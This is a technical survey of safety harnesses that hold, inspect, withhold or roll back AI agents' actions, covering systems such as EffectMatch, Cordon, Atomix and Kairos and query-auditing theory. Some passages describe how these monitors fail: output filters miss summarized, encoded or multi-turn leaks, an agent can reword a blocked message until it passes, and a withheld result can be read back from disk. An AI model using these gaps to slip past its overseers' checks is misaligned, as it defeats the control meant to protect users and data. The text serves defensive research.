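If predictions make agents safer because their content is right, spoiling the content should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tried this with binding predictions on the digital tasks. In another version, they replaced the prediction with the result of running the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the current state. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B:

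| Feedback | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Normal prediction | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Prediction reversed | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| Result from the sandbox | 84.71 | 78.30 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the safety gains don't depend on agents using the predictions properly. The test with unrelated text is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it kept the original judgment of whether the action was risky, as did three other tests that removed or damaged the explanation. The gate could still block dangerous actions, so it isn't surprising that safety held up. The agent lost the explanation of how to fix the problem, and it completed less of its work.

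Reversing the prediction did change the judgment, but the agent then completed very little, which left it few chances to break rules. With Gemini, the reversed predictions gave a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.70. A vendor that advertises a guardrail's safety score should therefore also report how much work the agent finished.

For Qwen and GLM, executing actions in a sandbox copy gave about the same safety score as predicting their results. For Gemini, the safety score was 82.38 with the sandbox and 72.20 with predictions, and the agent completed slightly more of its work with the sandbox. Violations remained in every case. Each rehearsal tested one action against the available safety checks, so it could miss violations of a rule that had no check, or harm caused by a combination of steps.

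### Who should ask for the rehearsal

Agents given a simulator don't always use it. In Zhao and colleagues' advisory arrangement, GPT-5.6-Terra asked for a prediction in 25 percent of digital tasks and in none of the household tasks. The other agents asked in 42 to 47 percent of digital tasks. After getting advice on a digital task, agents changed their next action about 90 percent of the time, but they corrected only 0 to 20 percent of unsafe actions.

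Agents can fail to benefit from rehearsing an action even when the predicted result is accurate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment in which to rehearse actions for games, navigation and robot tasks. Most of the models did worse on average with access to the copy, and the exceptions were all in the GPT-5 family. Across these tasks and a set of image questions, for which a video model supplied the simulations, some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Agents misused about 15 percent of the results. Some asked for the wrong simulation, and others misread the answer or failed to act on it. These tests measured success at the task, so they don't show how often a rehearsal would have prevented harm.

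*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) examines what a model gains by predicting the results of its own actions. The experiment used a text-based household simulator and 1,590 decisions, each with four possible actions. When three models were told the true result of every action before choosing, their accuracy rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. When they wrote their own predictions instead, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.1 points.

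In one of these decisions, the best choice was to pick up a CD from a garbage can. The agent also considered going to the garbage can, which would have done nothing because it was already there. But it predicted that it would arrive and find the CD, which made this action look better than the right one. The smallest of the three models predicted success for 86 percent of the actions that failed. The two larger models recognized failures mostly when they had already rated the action last, so their predictions added little new information.

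However, self-simulation did help over whole tasks. One model's success rate rose from 81.3 to 90.3 percent, even though about two thirds of the objects in its predictions weren't there. A note that only repeated the agent's earlier observations produced two thirds of that gain, so writing a prediction seems to have helped mainly by repeating information the agent already had.

So a model that checks its own plan for safety may catch a problem it overlooked, but probably not one that depends on information it lacks. In Chen and Chen's tests, predictions from a larger model raised the smallest model's accuracy by 5 points. Zhao and colleagues' results with other predictors suggest that using a different model won't always help, so it may be better to give the predictor evidence the agent lacks, such as the database's triggers or a supplier's record of late deliveries.

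The harness, rather than the agent, should decide when to rehearse an action, and it should use a dry run or a copy where one exists. Where only a prediction is available, a warning is a good reason to pause. An irreversible action should still get its usual checks when the forecast is no risk, because the predictors in these tests missed too many risky cases.

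## Running an action, inspecting its effects, then making them permanent

A rehearsal either runs outside the real system or stops before the real change. Some systems let the harness run the real action on the real system, inspect what changed, and only then decide whether to keep the change. Where this is possible, it is the best way to catch a harm that shows only when an action runs, because the harness can examine the actual effect instead of a forecast. The receiving system, or software in front of it, must be able to hold the effect until the harness decides.

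### One invoice, step by step

Catching the unapproved notification behind invoice 4711 takes EffectMatch several steps. On PostgreSQL, a widely used database, Zhang and colleagues describe them as follows:

1. The application approves one change, invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", before the agent's command runs.
2. EffectMatch looks for every route by which the agent's database account could make a lasting change or send something out. If it finds a route that it can neither record nor block, it refuses to run the command.
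3. It locks the tables it watches and reads their contents. These include tables that the command has no reason to touch, such as the notifications table.
4. It runs the command inside a transaction and keeps the transaction open.
5. It makes any postponed triggers run immediately. Some triggers wait until just before commit, so a check without this step could miss what they write.
6. It collects a record of every write. The watched tables have recording triggers of their own, which log a write whether it came from the command or from another trigger.
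7. It compares the records with the approved change, finds the notification and rolls back both writes.

If the records had matched, EffectMatch would have checked the routes again and committed the same transaction. A single-use permit ties the commit to the changes EffectMatch inspected, so nobody can substitute different ones after the check.

### Match, mismatch or incomplete evidence

The *approved outcome*, A, is a list of the lasting changes that the approver accepts. The *observed outcome*, E, is a list of the changes that the action made in the part of the system that EffectMatch watches. Both lists count repeats, so two identical notifications differ from one. For the invoice:

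A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification for invoice 4711}

Zhang and colleagues define three verdicts:

- **Match:** the evidence is complete, and E = A.
- **Mismatch:** the evidence is complete, and E ≠ A. An extra change, a missing one and a wrong value all count.
- **Incomplete evidence:** EffectMatch can't establish that it saw every change it was supposed to watch.

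If EffectMatch had no records from the notifications table, E would contain only the invoice change and would match A exactly. Counting the records can't reveal whether any are missing, so EffectMatch checks the routes before it runs the command. If the evidence is incomplete while the effect is still held, EffectMatch rolls back, as it would for a mismatch.

Someone also has to choose how detailed the lists are. If they record only how many rows each table gained, an import of 200 customers passes even if one name is wrong. If they record only the difference between the start and the end, they miss a value that the action changed and then changed back. Missing such a change may be fine in a draft, but not when a permission was briefly open.

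### Who writes the approved outcome

The agent shouldn't supply A. If it worked out A from its own command, a match would show only that the command did what the agent expected. Zhang and colleagues leave supplying A to the application or the task's owner.

In one test of EffectMatch, a customer wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled in an order. The phone has arrived, but the phone case hasn't shipped. "Cancel the order" doesn't specify which changes to make, so a business rule has to work them out from the order's starting state: cancel the case, refund its price of 35 to the original payment methods, mark the order as partially cancelled and leave everything else alone. EffectMatch rejected the result when the refund was changed to 36. The same rule can work out the right changes for other orders, so the developer writes it once for each kind of task.

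This can still be a lot of work. The researchers wrote approved outcomes for 3 of the 21 database tasks in a public benchmark. Most of the others needed further setup or required features their software didn't support, such as new triggers. In one of the three, the detailed instructions implied that the company would end up with nine employees, but the last sentence said ten, so the researchers had to pick a number before they could check anything.

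For some tasks, nobody can specify the exact outcome without doing the task first. If an agent is merging duplicate customers in a spreadsheet, producing the correct list of rows is the task itself. The owner can instead set limits, for example that only the customer table may change and that no merge may combine records with different dates of birth. Limits are easier to write, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated. A person can also review the merged rows before the harness commits them.

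### Results on business tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, chosen because the request determined the right answer. They wrote each approved outcome from the request and the starting data before running anything. Then they replayed the tool calls with four kinds of fault: a missing write, a repeated write, a wrong value and an unrelated change to an email address.

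In 117 runs, the fault led to a wrong result, and EffectMatch rejected all 117. A simpler method that rolls back whenever a tool returns an error made all of them permanent, because a wrong refund doesn't cause an error. In another 27 runs, the agent's call ran twice but the final state was still right. EffectMatch kept all 27 results, while the simpler method rolled back 12.

A larger test used 206 tasks, with 618 runs in each cell of this table:

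| | No check | Roll back on a tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs that ended in the right state | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved after a missing write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved after a repeated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Rolling back every run that had an error discarded 21 clean runs in which a tool call failed but later calls fixed the problem. An error partway through a task is therefore a poor reason to discard the result.

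The perfect score on clean runs is less impressive than it looks, because the approved outcome for each of these 206 tasks was the saved result of an earlier clean run, and EffectMatch only had to match that result. The researchers also planted all the faults themselves. Their tests show that the comparison works when the approved outcome is right and the records are complete. They don't measure how often real agents cause such faults or how often an operator would write the wrong outcome.

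The researchers also tested EffectMatch with live agents, in 54 runs on six of the tasks. The agents made the right changes every time, but three runs didn't save them. The harness holds changes until they are committed, and in those runs it failed to start the final check when the model finished. After the researchers fixed this, reruns of all three succeeded.

Holding and checking a result before saving it adds little delay. On 18 tasks in local simulators, this took 4.35 times as long as saving the result directly, but the difference was only about 1.1 milliseconds. For a PostgreSQL operation with five changes, checking the routes raised the total time from 13.3 to 29.1 milliseconds. These delays won't noticeably slow an agent that spends several seconds on each step.

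### Why a transaction is not enough by itself

A transaction saves all of its changes or none, which prevents half-finished work, such as a transfer that debits one account without crediting the other. It can still save unwanted changes. The notification was part of the same transaction as the invoice update, so an ordinary commit would have saved both.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on MySQL, another common database. Plain transactions committed every faulty variant of eight operations, whether the fault was an extra write or a missing statement. With a comparison added before the commit, the database rejected all 80 faulty runs and committed all 40 clean ones.

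*Atomix* describes software that groups an agent's effects into transactions and controls when they become permanent, but doesn't judge whether they are right. In one test, the software committed all 22 invalid results, but it committed none once the researchers added a check on the content before the commit.

An operator who already uses a database with transactions may not need a system as elaborate as EffectMatch. An ordinary check inside the open transaction can also catch an extra write, provided it can compare a complete record of the changes with the approved outcome. The usual mistake is to skip this check and commit as soon as the command returns success.

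### Three kinds of receiving system

An invoice database can hold its changes, but a bank can't hold a transfer just because a customer's harness would like to inspect it. Zhang and colleagues sort receiving systems by how much control they give the harness:

| Receiving system | Example | Before the effect is permanent | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can hold effects | A database with transactions, or a web service with drafts | The harness inspects the effects and can discard them | The harness confirms that the commit succeeded |
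| It can't hold effects, but the harness controls every request | A payment service that the agent can reach only through the harness | The harness writes the request from the approved outcome and prevents duplicates | The harness queries the result |
| Neither | A partner's service with no drafts and no protection against duplicates | The harness restricts the requests that pass through it | The harness uses whatever evidence it can get |

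In the middle row, the harness builds the request from the approved outcome instead of letting the agent write it, so the agent can't add a field that nobody approved. The harness also attaches an identifier that lets the service detect a repeated request. But the harness can't determine in advance what the service will do with the request. If the service has a trigger like the one on the invoice table, the harness can detect the result only afterwards, when it can stop later steps but can't roll anything back.

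Which row applies depends on who is making the change. A shop that runs its own order database can hold an address change in an open transaction, but a customer's agent making the same change through the shop's website can't, unless the shop offers a draft. Operators choosing between suppliers could reasonably ask whether each one offers a draft mode, since it exposes a whole class of late-showing harms while somebody can still stop them.

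### Holding a whole task

EffectMatch needs somebody to state the right result. Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, needs only rules about what must not happen, and it applies them to everything an agent did in a task. In their outage example, where an API key in the logs could end up in a Slack message, it works like this:

1. The agent reads the logs, and Cordon records that the result contains a secret.
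2. The agent writes a summary, and Cordon records that it came from the logs.
3. The note goes into a private copy of the agent's files. When the agent reads the file again, it gets the private version, so it can build on its own work.
4. The Slack message waits in the outbox.
5. Cordon checks the files, the message and the record of where each piece came from, all together. It finds a path from the secret to the Slack channel.
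6. If nobody has authorized that channel to receive the secret, Cordon discards the file changes and cancels the message. Otherwise it copies the changes into the real workspace and releases the message.

Following the path probably causes some false alarms, since a summary can come from the logs and still give nothing away.

The private copy also exposes hidden effects. In another case, an agent follows a setup note and runs a helper command that looks routine. The command adds lines to an SSH configuration file, which controls how the computer connects to other machines. The request doesn't mention that file, but the change is visible in the private copy after the command runs. In a third case, a clean-up command stays inside the folder it is allowed to use but deletes far more files than the policy permits. Cordon counts the deletions before any real file is deleted.

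Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that combined nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of risk. They wrote adapters that imitate each defense's strategy, such as checking the tool call or filtering the output, rather than testing the defenses as sold.

| Arrangement | Stopped before commit | Noticed only after commit | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 | 0 | 45 |
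| Adapters modeled on existing defenses | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon's rules describe, so a perfect score was possible from the start. The comparison still shows that the adapters often failed because the evidence was spread over several steps or appeared only when a command ran. But it doesn't show how well Cordon would handle a harm that no rule covers. For example, Cordon probably wouldn't stop an agent that follows every rule but refunds the wrong customer.

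Cordon didn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. On a subset of one standard benchmark, agents scored 87.5 percent without it and 90.0 percent with it. On a subset of another, they scored 100 percent either way. In the risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds with no defense. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when somebody approved every flagged transaction, mostly because of the wait for approval, and 23.6 seconds when Cordon rejected them, because rejected tasks ended early.

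Discarding a private copy is also cleaner than repairing the real files. In 15 trials, Cordon's rollback typically took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work every time. Git's restore and reset commands typically left 73 differences, because Git doesn't manage files that nobody has added to its history. Adding a command that deletes such files helped, but the agent still couldn't resume in the 3 trials where it had changed a file's permissions.

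### Queues for outgoing messages

Business software has long used outboxes, in which a program saves an outgoing message in its own records and a separate step sends it later. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system for checking workflows that a model has written. The system sends outside effects through an outbox only after the commit, so that none are sent without a record.

A queue can solve the hardest case from earlier, in which the shop's software emails a customer's new address to every contact on the order. Suppose the shop's trigger writes the emails to an outgoing-mail table in the same database instead of sending them itself. The harness can then change the address in an open transaction, find the unexpected emails in that table and roll everything back before anyone receives them. If the trigger contacts the mail server directly, the emails have already been sent when the harness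 checks for effects, and rolling back the address doesn't recall them.

A queue helps the customer's own agent much less. The agent can hold its request to the shop in an outbox, but a reviewer can't learn anything about the emails from the request, which contains only the new address, because none of the shop's software has run yet.

*Atomix* queues only some effects. If an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation, Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because the agent can cancel them, but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. But the hotel can see its reservation from the start, so that effect has already committed. Cancelling it is compensation, which may incur a fee. Cordon would treat the reservation as an outgoing effect and hold it until the end of the task, by which time the room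 might be gone.

The researchers tested the email part with 500 messages that shouldn't have gone out, for reasons such as a failed tool, outdated information or a timeout:

| Method | Invalid messages sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

All the methods delivered the 500 valid messages. Two older methods also stopped every invalid message, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with about 17 for Atomix. The Atomix code includes a label marking whether the tool's effects are reversible. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out, so a queue is reliable only if each tool is labeled correctly.

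Releasing the queue can also go wrong. If a task ends with an email and a bank transfer, the harness has to send one before the other, and the second may fail after the first can no longer be undone. *Atomix* points out that software on the agent's side can't prevent this, because the mail server and the bank would both have to support a shared commit. The harness can reduce the damage by releasing the effect that is most likely to fail first. For example, it can make the transfer first and send a confirmation email only if the transfer succeeds.

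A different problem arises if the harness sends a message and crashes before recording that it did. After a restart, it can't determine whether to send the message again. Cordon resends only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt didn't complete, and otherwise leaves the case for a person to resolve. Wang and colleagues reviewed several systems of this kind and found that none removes the need to check what outside services have already received.

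### When the agent needs a real reply

An agent can continue after its email goes into a queue, because it rarely needs anything back except an acknowledgment. It can't continue in the same way after a search for flights, since the next step depends on the results. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, sort effects by what the agent needs:

- **File changes.** The harness applies them to a private copy, and the agent continues with that copy.
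- **Requests whose reply the agent doesn't need yet.** The harness holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- **Requests whose reply the agent needs.** The harness has to allow or refuse the request before sending it.

The Kairos system first applies a written policy to each effect. It holds the effects that the policy can't settle until a model or a person can judge them with more of the task visible. Agents using Kairos completed 85.1 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, about the same as with no protection. When Kairos instead refused every effect that the policy couldn't settle, they completed 42.7 percent, so holding effects for later judgment preserved about half of the completed tasks.

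Stand-in replies cause problems when later steps depend on them. Suppose an agent opens a support ticket, gets a stand-in reply without a real ticket number, and then needs to email that number to a customer. Kairos has to resolve the held ticket request before it releases anything based on the stand-in. On a set of open-ended tasks that also contained attacks, tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded 90 percent as often as usual, compared with 62 percent for those that continued past two or more.

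Refusing a held effect also leaves the agent wrongly believing that the effect took place. Kairos can discard the ticket, but the agent's context still contains the stand-in reply. Hempel and colleagues therefore have Kairos notify the agent of the refusal, so that it doesn't tell the customer to expect a call. The data-analysis agent in *Agentic Transaction* goes further and removes failed attempts from its memory as well as its files. That is possible only when the developer controls the agent's memory, but Kairos is meant for agents whose internals the operator can't change.

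These limits suggest holding effects no longer than the check requires. An agent that changes a file, tests it and commits it before starting the next job has fewer stand-ins to track than one that holds a whole day's work. But checking fewer steps at a time may miss a harm that appears only when the steps are combined, as with the logs and the Slack message. It is probably best to check together the smallest group of steps that somebody would want to keep or discard as a whole.

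### Locks, slow checks and changing state

EffectMatch keeps its tables locked until it commits or rolls back, so that nobody changes the data during the comparison. The lock hardly matters when the check takes 30 milliseconds. But if a manager must approve the result and takes ten minutes to answer, other programs can't update those tables in the meantime, and a busy shop would stop taking orders.

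Waiting adds up quickly when several agents use locks. *Atomix* measured an average wait of 112 milliseconds when four agents worked on the same orders and each locked its data for a whole workflow. With a single lock for everything, 64 agents waited about 2.4 seconds each, even though they were working on unrelated orders.

Atomix avoids long locks with a version check, like the one that protects file edits. If the data has changed before the commit, it discards the result and runs the action again. Its agents had no measurable lock waits in those tests.

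But the version check can be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to publish a data snapshot after reading that it passed validation. If somebody then adds an audit note, the snapshot's version number goes up, but publishing it is still fine. The number also goes up if the snapshot fails a later validation, and then publishing it would be a mistake. A version check stops publication in both cases, while checking whether the snapshot is still valid stops it only in the second. But to check conditions instead of versions, somebody has to know which conditions matter and include them all.

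When a person has to approve an action's effects, the harness can run the action in a transaction, save the list of changes and roll back, so it doesn't keep the transaction open while it waits. Once the person approves the list, perhaps an hour later, the harness runs the action again and commits only if the new changes match the list. This works well for a database update. If the action depends on a value that will be different on the second run, such as a price or a generated reference number, the changes won't match unless the comparison allows for that difference.

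### Effects outside the boundary

A rollback undoes only changes to what the system holds, and even inside a database a few changes remain. Many databases hand out invoice numbers from a counter that doesn't go back after a rollback, so a rejected invoice can leave a gap in the numbering. That is usually harmless, although an auditor may ask about it. A database function that writes a file on the server or calls another company's website is more serious, because the rollback doesn't undo the write or the call.

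EffectMatch deals with this by refusing to run when it finds a route it can't watch or block, or a database extension it doesn't support. The operator has to register the tables, triggers and functions in advance. EffectMatch therefore works well for a database with a stable set of routine operations, but poorly for an agent that explores unfamiliar systems. It assumes that administrators don't change certain settings during a run, though a final check catches some of those changes.

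Cordon works at the point where the harness passes calls to tools. If it can't determine what a tool does, it either refuses the call or records that an effect happened outside its control. Operators should know which it will do, because recording a payment that has already gone through doesn't reverse it.

Kairos puts its boundary around the whole virtual machine in which the agent runs, so the agent can't avoid the check by writing a script instead of calling a named tool. But at that level, the monitor has access to files and network traffic rather than a request to "cancel order 7281", which makes some business rules harder to write. Hempel and colleagues measured an overhead of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request. Their tests of agent performance used simulated tools connected through an adapter, so the results don't show how well the monitor would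 interpret real traffic.

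## Withholding results and stopping later steps

Even when a harness can't hold an action's effects for inspection, it still controls who receives the result and which steps run next. Withholding either one undoes nothing in the receiving system, but it can keep the harm from spreading. The harness can withhold three things:

| What the harness withholds | Harm it can prevent | What has already happened |
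|---|---|---|
| Data from the agent | The model copies a secret into a later request | The action has run, and the harness has the data |
| Output from the user or an outsider | That person learns something they shouldn't | The agent has the data and may use it elsewhere |
| Permission for later steps to begin | Other steps build on a wrong result | The wrong result is in place |

Suppose a clinic's agent looks up a patient's file to reschedule an appointment, and the result includes psychiatric notes. If the harness removes the notes before the model reads the result, the model can't repeat them. If the harness only filters what the agent writes to the user, the model can still copy the notes into a calendar entry that all the front-desk staff read.

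### Reads and writes

Suppression works best on reads that are dangerous because of what they return, such as the clinic's lookup or the log that contained an API key. The harness can run the clinic's query, inspect the reply, and remove any notes. The query changes nothing in the database, except perhaps an access log. The harm would come from disclosing the notes, which doesn't happen until the harness passes the reply on.

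Whether withholding a result protects the data depends on where the data goes. If another company hosts the model, passing the tool's reply to the model also sends it to that company, so the harness has to inspect the reply first. The tool's server may also keep a copy in its logs. Some reads disclose information in the request itself. If the agent searches the web for a patient's name and symptoms, the search company receives both before it returns any results, so withholding the results doesn't prevent the disclosure.

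Withholding a result works worst when the action was a write, because the agent may repeat an action that has already run. Suppose the agent creates an online account for a patient, and the reply contains an account number and a temporary password. If the harness withholds the whole reply because of the password, the agent may create a second account. It is better to remove only the password and pass on the account number. If the harness has to withhold everything, it should at least tell the agent that the action ran and shouldn't be repeated.

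Withholding the result of a bad write from the agent can also hide evidence of the mistake. If the agent cancels the wrong patient's appointment, the reply may contain that patient's name, which is the best chance of anyone noticing the error. A harness that withholds such a reply should send it to a person who is allowed to read it.

### Suppressing an action and suppressing its result

In computer science, "suppression" usually means something stronger. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe monitors that sit between a program and the machine it runs on, and can change the program's actions before they take effect. They define four kinds:

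- A **truncation** monitor can only stop the program when it attempts something forbidden.
- A **suppression** monitor can also skip a single action and let the program continue.
- An **insertion** monitor can add actions or stop the program, but can't skip an action.
- An **edit** monitor can do all of these.

In one of their examples, a system has both authenticated and unauthenticated logins, and the rule is that users must log in with authentication. An unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. When a program attempts an unauthenticated login, a truncation monitor must either allow it, though an authenticated login may never follow, or stop the program, which may have been about to log in properly. A suppression monitor can skip the first login and wait. If the authenticated login follows, skipping the first one did no harm.

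An insertion monitor suits a different rule, which requires passengers on a San Francisco cable car to show a ticket before or after boarding. When somebody boards without having shown a ticket, the monitor inserts that step. It doesn't matter if the passenger shows the ticket again later. An edit monitor can skip an action and add it back once the rest of the sequence proves acceptable, much as Cordon does with messages in its outbox.

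A monitor can suppress a login before it happens, but a harness that withholds a result has already let the action run and suppresses only the delivery of the result. Whether this enforces a rule depends on which event the rule forbids. After a query runs, the harness can still enforce "the agent must not receive psychiatric notes" by withholding the result. It can't enforce "no program may open the notes without the patient's consent" that way, because the query has already opened them. As Ligatti and colleagues write about rules on access, "There is no way to 'un-access' the resource", so the second rule needs a precondition check before the query runs.

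Ligatti and colleagues also prove that the power to skip or add actions helps less when a program has to wait for replies. They call enforcement precise if the monitor never interferes with a sequence that obeys the rule, and passes on each action in that sequence before considering the next. This is often the right standard for interactive programs, which need a value back before they can continue. If such a program might attempt any sequence of actions, every kind of monitor can precisely enforce only safety properties, the same class that Schneider found for monitors that can only stop a program. Skipping an action counts as interference even if later actions would have made it legitimate. An agent that needs the results of a flight search is in much the same position, because it can't sensibly choose a flight if the harness holds back the results until the agent's next action.

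An agent can also get a withheld result another way. If a command saves the query's output to disk, the agent can still open the file even when the command's reply is withheld.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Withholding a result because of what it contains can itself reveal information. Researchers studied this in statistical databases, which answer questions about groups while protecting the values of individuals. An auditor here is a program that decides whether to answer each question.

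Suppose a database contains three secret numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a user already knows that the largest is 9. The user now asks for the largest of *a* and *b*. An auditor that looks at the true answer would reason as follows:

- If the answer is 9, giving it is safe, because the user can't tell whether *a* or *b* is the 9.
- If the answer is below 9, giving it would reveal that *c* is 9, so the auditor refuses.

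The auditor refuses only in the second case, so a refusal also reveals that *c* is 9. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) gives a version with four numbers and adds that answering only postpones the problem, because the user can next ask about two of the remaining three and the auditor then faces the same choice.

A refusal can also reveal protected values when combined with a later answer. In an example from Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing*, every number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. A user asks for the sum of the first two numbers, and the auditor refuses. The user can infer that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100, since other sums would have been safe to give. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third, and the auditor answers 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so the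 first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

Kenthapadi (2006) found that earlier auditors had overlooked the information a refusal can reveal, and that an attacker could use some of those auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database. In the remedy Kenthapadi developed with Mishra and Nissim, the auditor decides whether to answer using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has. It refuses if any possible answer consistent with the earlier ones would reveal a secret value. The user could have predicted this decision, so a refusal adds no information.

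The remedy blocks some useful answers. In the example with three numbers, the auditor can never rule out an answer below 9 in advance, so it refuses even when the true answer is 9. If each number is equally likely to be the largest, the answer would have been harmless two times in three.

An auditor may have to refuse far more queries when the data is yes-or-no. Suppose a researcher asks how many of twenty patients have a disease. The answer could be twenty, which would reveal every patient's diagnosis. Shmatikov points out that such an answer is possible for any group, so an auditor that considers every possible answer would refuse even the first count. Kenthapadi also defines a weaker standard that allows an answer to slightly change the odds that a person's value lies in a given range. Shmatikov lists adding random noise to the answers as another option. *Statistical Database Auditing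 Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a third approach, in which the auditor works out what each refusal reveals and accounts for it in later decisions.

The clinic's harness has the same problem. If it withholds a reply only when the file contains psychiatric notes, the missing reply reveals that the patient has some. The harness could avoid this by withholding the notes field for every patient, even when it is empty. But that rule doesn't depend on the query's result, so it is a precondition check that could be applied before the query runs. It doesn't use the extra evidence that made running the query useful.

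An operator can choose between the two methods by asking whether the existence of the data is sensitive. If a harness removes a key from a log and notifies the agent, the notice reveals very little, so inspecting the result is the better method. But the existence of psychiatric notes may be most of the secret. The number of queries a user can send also matters, since someone who can send a thousand can learn a lot from the pattern of refusals.

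### Filters on what leaves the agent

Many operators check for sensitive data when the agent is about to send something to a user or an outside service. Chen and colleagues cite NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard as examples of tools for this. They find that such filters can catch data leaked verbatim but are unreliable when the agent has summarized the data, encoded it, or spread it over several turns.

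Suppose the clinic's filter blocks any message to an outsider that contains the name or code of a psychiatric diagnosis. The agent writes to a patient's employer, "He needs a week off to adjust to his new antipsychotic." The filter allows the message because it contains no listed term, but the employer can guess the diagnosis. A language model that checks the meaning of messages would probably catch this one. It would have more trouble with a message that is harmful only if the reader has already received another one.

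Deng gives an example with a table of sales commissions. To protect each employee's figures, a rule blocks any total that covers fewer than two records. A user asks for all domestic commissions in the first quarter and gets 2,500, then asks for the same total without Alice and gets 1,700. Both requests follow the rule and neither answer states Alice's commission, but subtracting one from the other shows that it is 800. A filter that checks each answer separately can't prevent this.

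The auditor can prevent it by keeping a record of the questions it has answered. Each total is an equation, and Deng describes a standard method for testing whether the equations together determine any single value. If the amounts can be any real numbers, the test depends only on which records each total covers, so a refusal reveals nothing about the amounts. This doesn't hold for yes-or-no data, where a single total can reveal every value, or for an agent's written summaries, which nobody can reduce to equations.

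Filtering data usually works better before it reaches the agent, when a secret still has its original form. Such filtering doesn't help if the agent needs the sensitive data, for example to check whether two of a patient's drugs interact. The harness then has to track which messages draw on that data, as Cordon does, or limit where the agent can send anything. It should also limit how often the agent can resubmit a blocked message, because the agent may reword it until the filter no longer detects the problem.

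### Stopping the steps that depend on a result

Withholding data doesn't help when the action has made a wrong change, but stopping the next step can keep the harm from getting worse. If a refund is wrong, the harness can still stop the agent from emailing the customer about it or copying it into the monthly accounts.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and track problems as "issues". GitHub doesn't let EffectMatch hold a change to an issue for inspection, so the runtime relied on readback. After each request to change an issue, it queried the title, body, state, labels and assignees again and compared them with the approved values. The researchers ran eight operations five times under each of three conditions:

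| Condition | Readback | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing interfered | All fields matched in 40 of 40 runs | Allowed |
| The title changed by a separate route | Mismatch found in 40 of 40 runs | Blocked in all 40 |
| Readback was unavailable | No result | Blocked in all 40 |

EffectMatch also blocked automatic resending in the runs where it stopped the next step. It didn't reverse anything on GitHub, so the wrong titles stayed there, and anyone who opened those issues could still read and act on them.

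The wrong title didn't come from the request that EffectMatch was checking. The test therefore shows that readback can detect a wrong state, but not that it can identify the cause. If a colleague had legitimately edited the title just before the readback, the next step would have stopped too. The comparison also covered only five fields, so it would have missed an unwanted comment on the issue.

A harness can often stop later steps before anyone knows exactly what went wrong. In another test with a remote service, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of evidence about a change that had already taken effect. Ordinary audit records didn't show whether the result was right, while a complete record of the changes showed that it was wrong. Dependent steps stopped in both cases. Being able to stop without a complete record is useful because customers of a remote service rarely have one. But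 if readback fails for an hour, a harness that stops when the result is uncertain will also stop work that follows correct changes.

The harness needs to stop only the steps that depend on the doubtful result. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 80 cases in which steps formed a chain, branched, joined or combined these patterns. When a step failed partway through, that step and everything that depended on it stopped, but the effects of completed steps stayed. In the cases where two steps fed into a third, the effects of both earlier steps remained.

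Stopping can therefore leave a job half done. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel when the airport transfer fails, the traveler has both bookings but no way to get from the airport to the hotel. When EffectMatch found an obstacle before the first step, it stopped the plan before anything had changed. Checking every step for foreseeable problems before running the first one is worthwhile, even if the harness will check each step again later.

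### Verdicts that survive a restart

The next step often runs in a different program from the one that checked the result, such as a scheduler that starts the job overnight. If the checking program keeps its verdict only in memory, the verdict is lost when that program crashes or restarts. The scheduler may then find only the tool's success message and run the next step.

EffectMatch saves each verdict in a journal, and a program must read the verdict before starting a dependent step. If there is no verdict, the step waits. EffectMatch blocked a dependent action in all 20 runs when the saved record of a mismatch was in place, but the action went ahead in all 20 when Zhang and colleagues removed the record.

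They also tested what happens when a program exits at an awkward moment. They ran each of 18 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks five times, for 90 runs per row in the table below. After each run, two new processes read the saved records to check whether the next step could begin.

| What happened in the run | Correct result saved | Verdict saved | Next step allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program finished normally | 90 | 90 | 90 |
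| It exited before saving the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It exited after saving the result but before saving the verdict | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| It exited after saving both | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| It skipped the first write, then exited after saving the verdict | 35 | 90 | 35 |

The two new processes never recorded permission for the same step twice. In the last row, skipping the first write did not change the final result in 35 runs, so the next step could begin. In the other 55 runs, the result was wrong and the saved verdict was a rejection.

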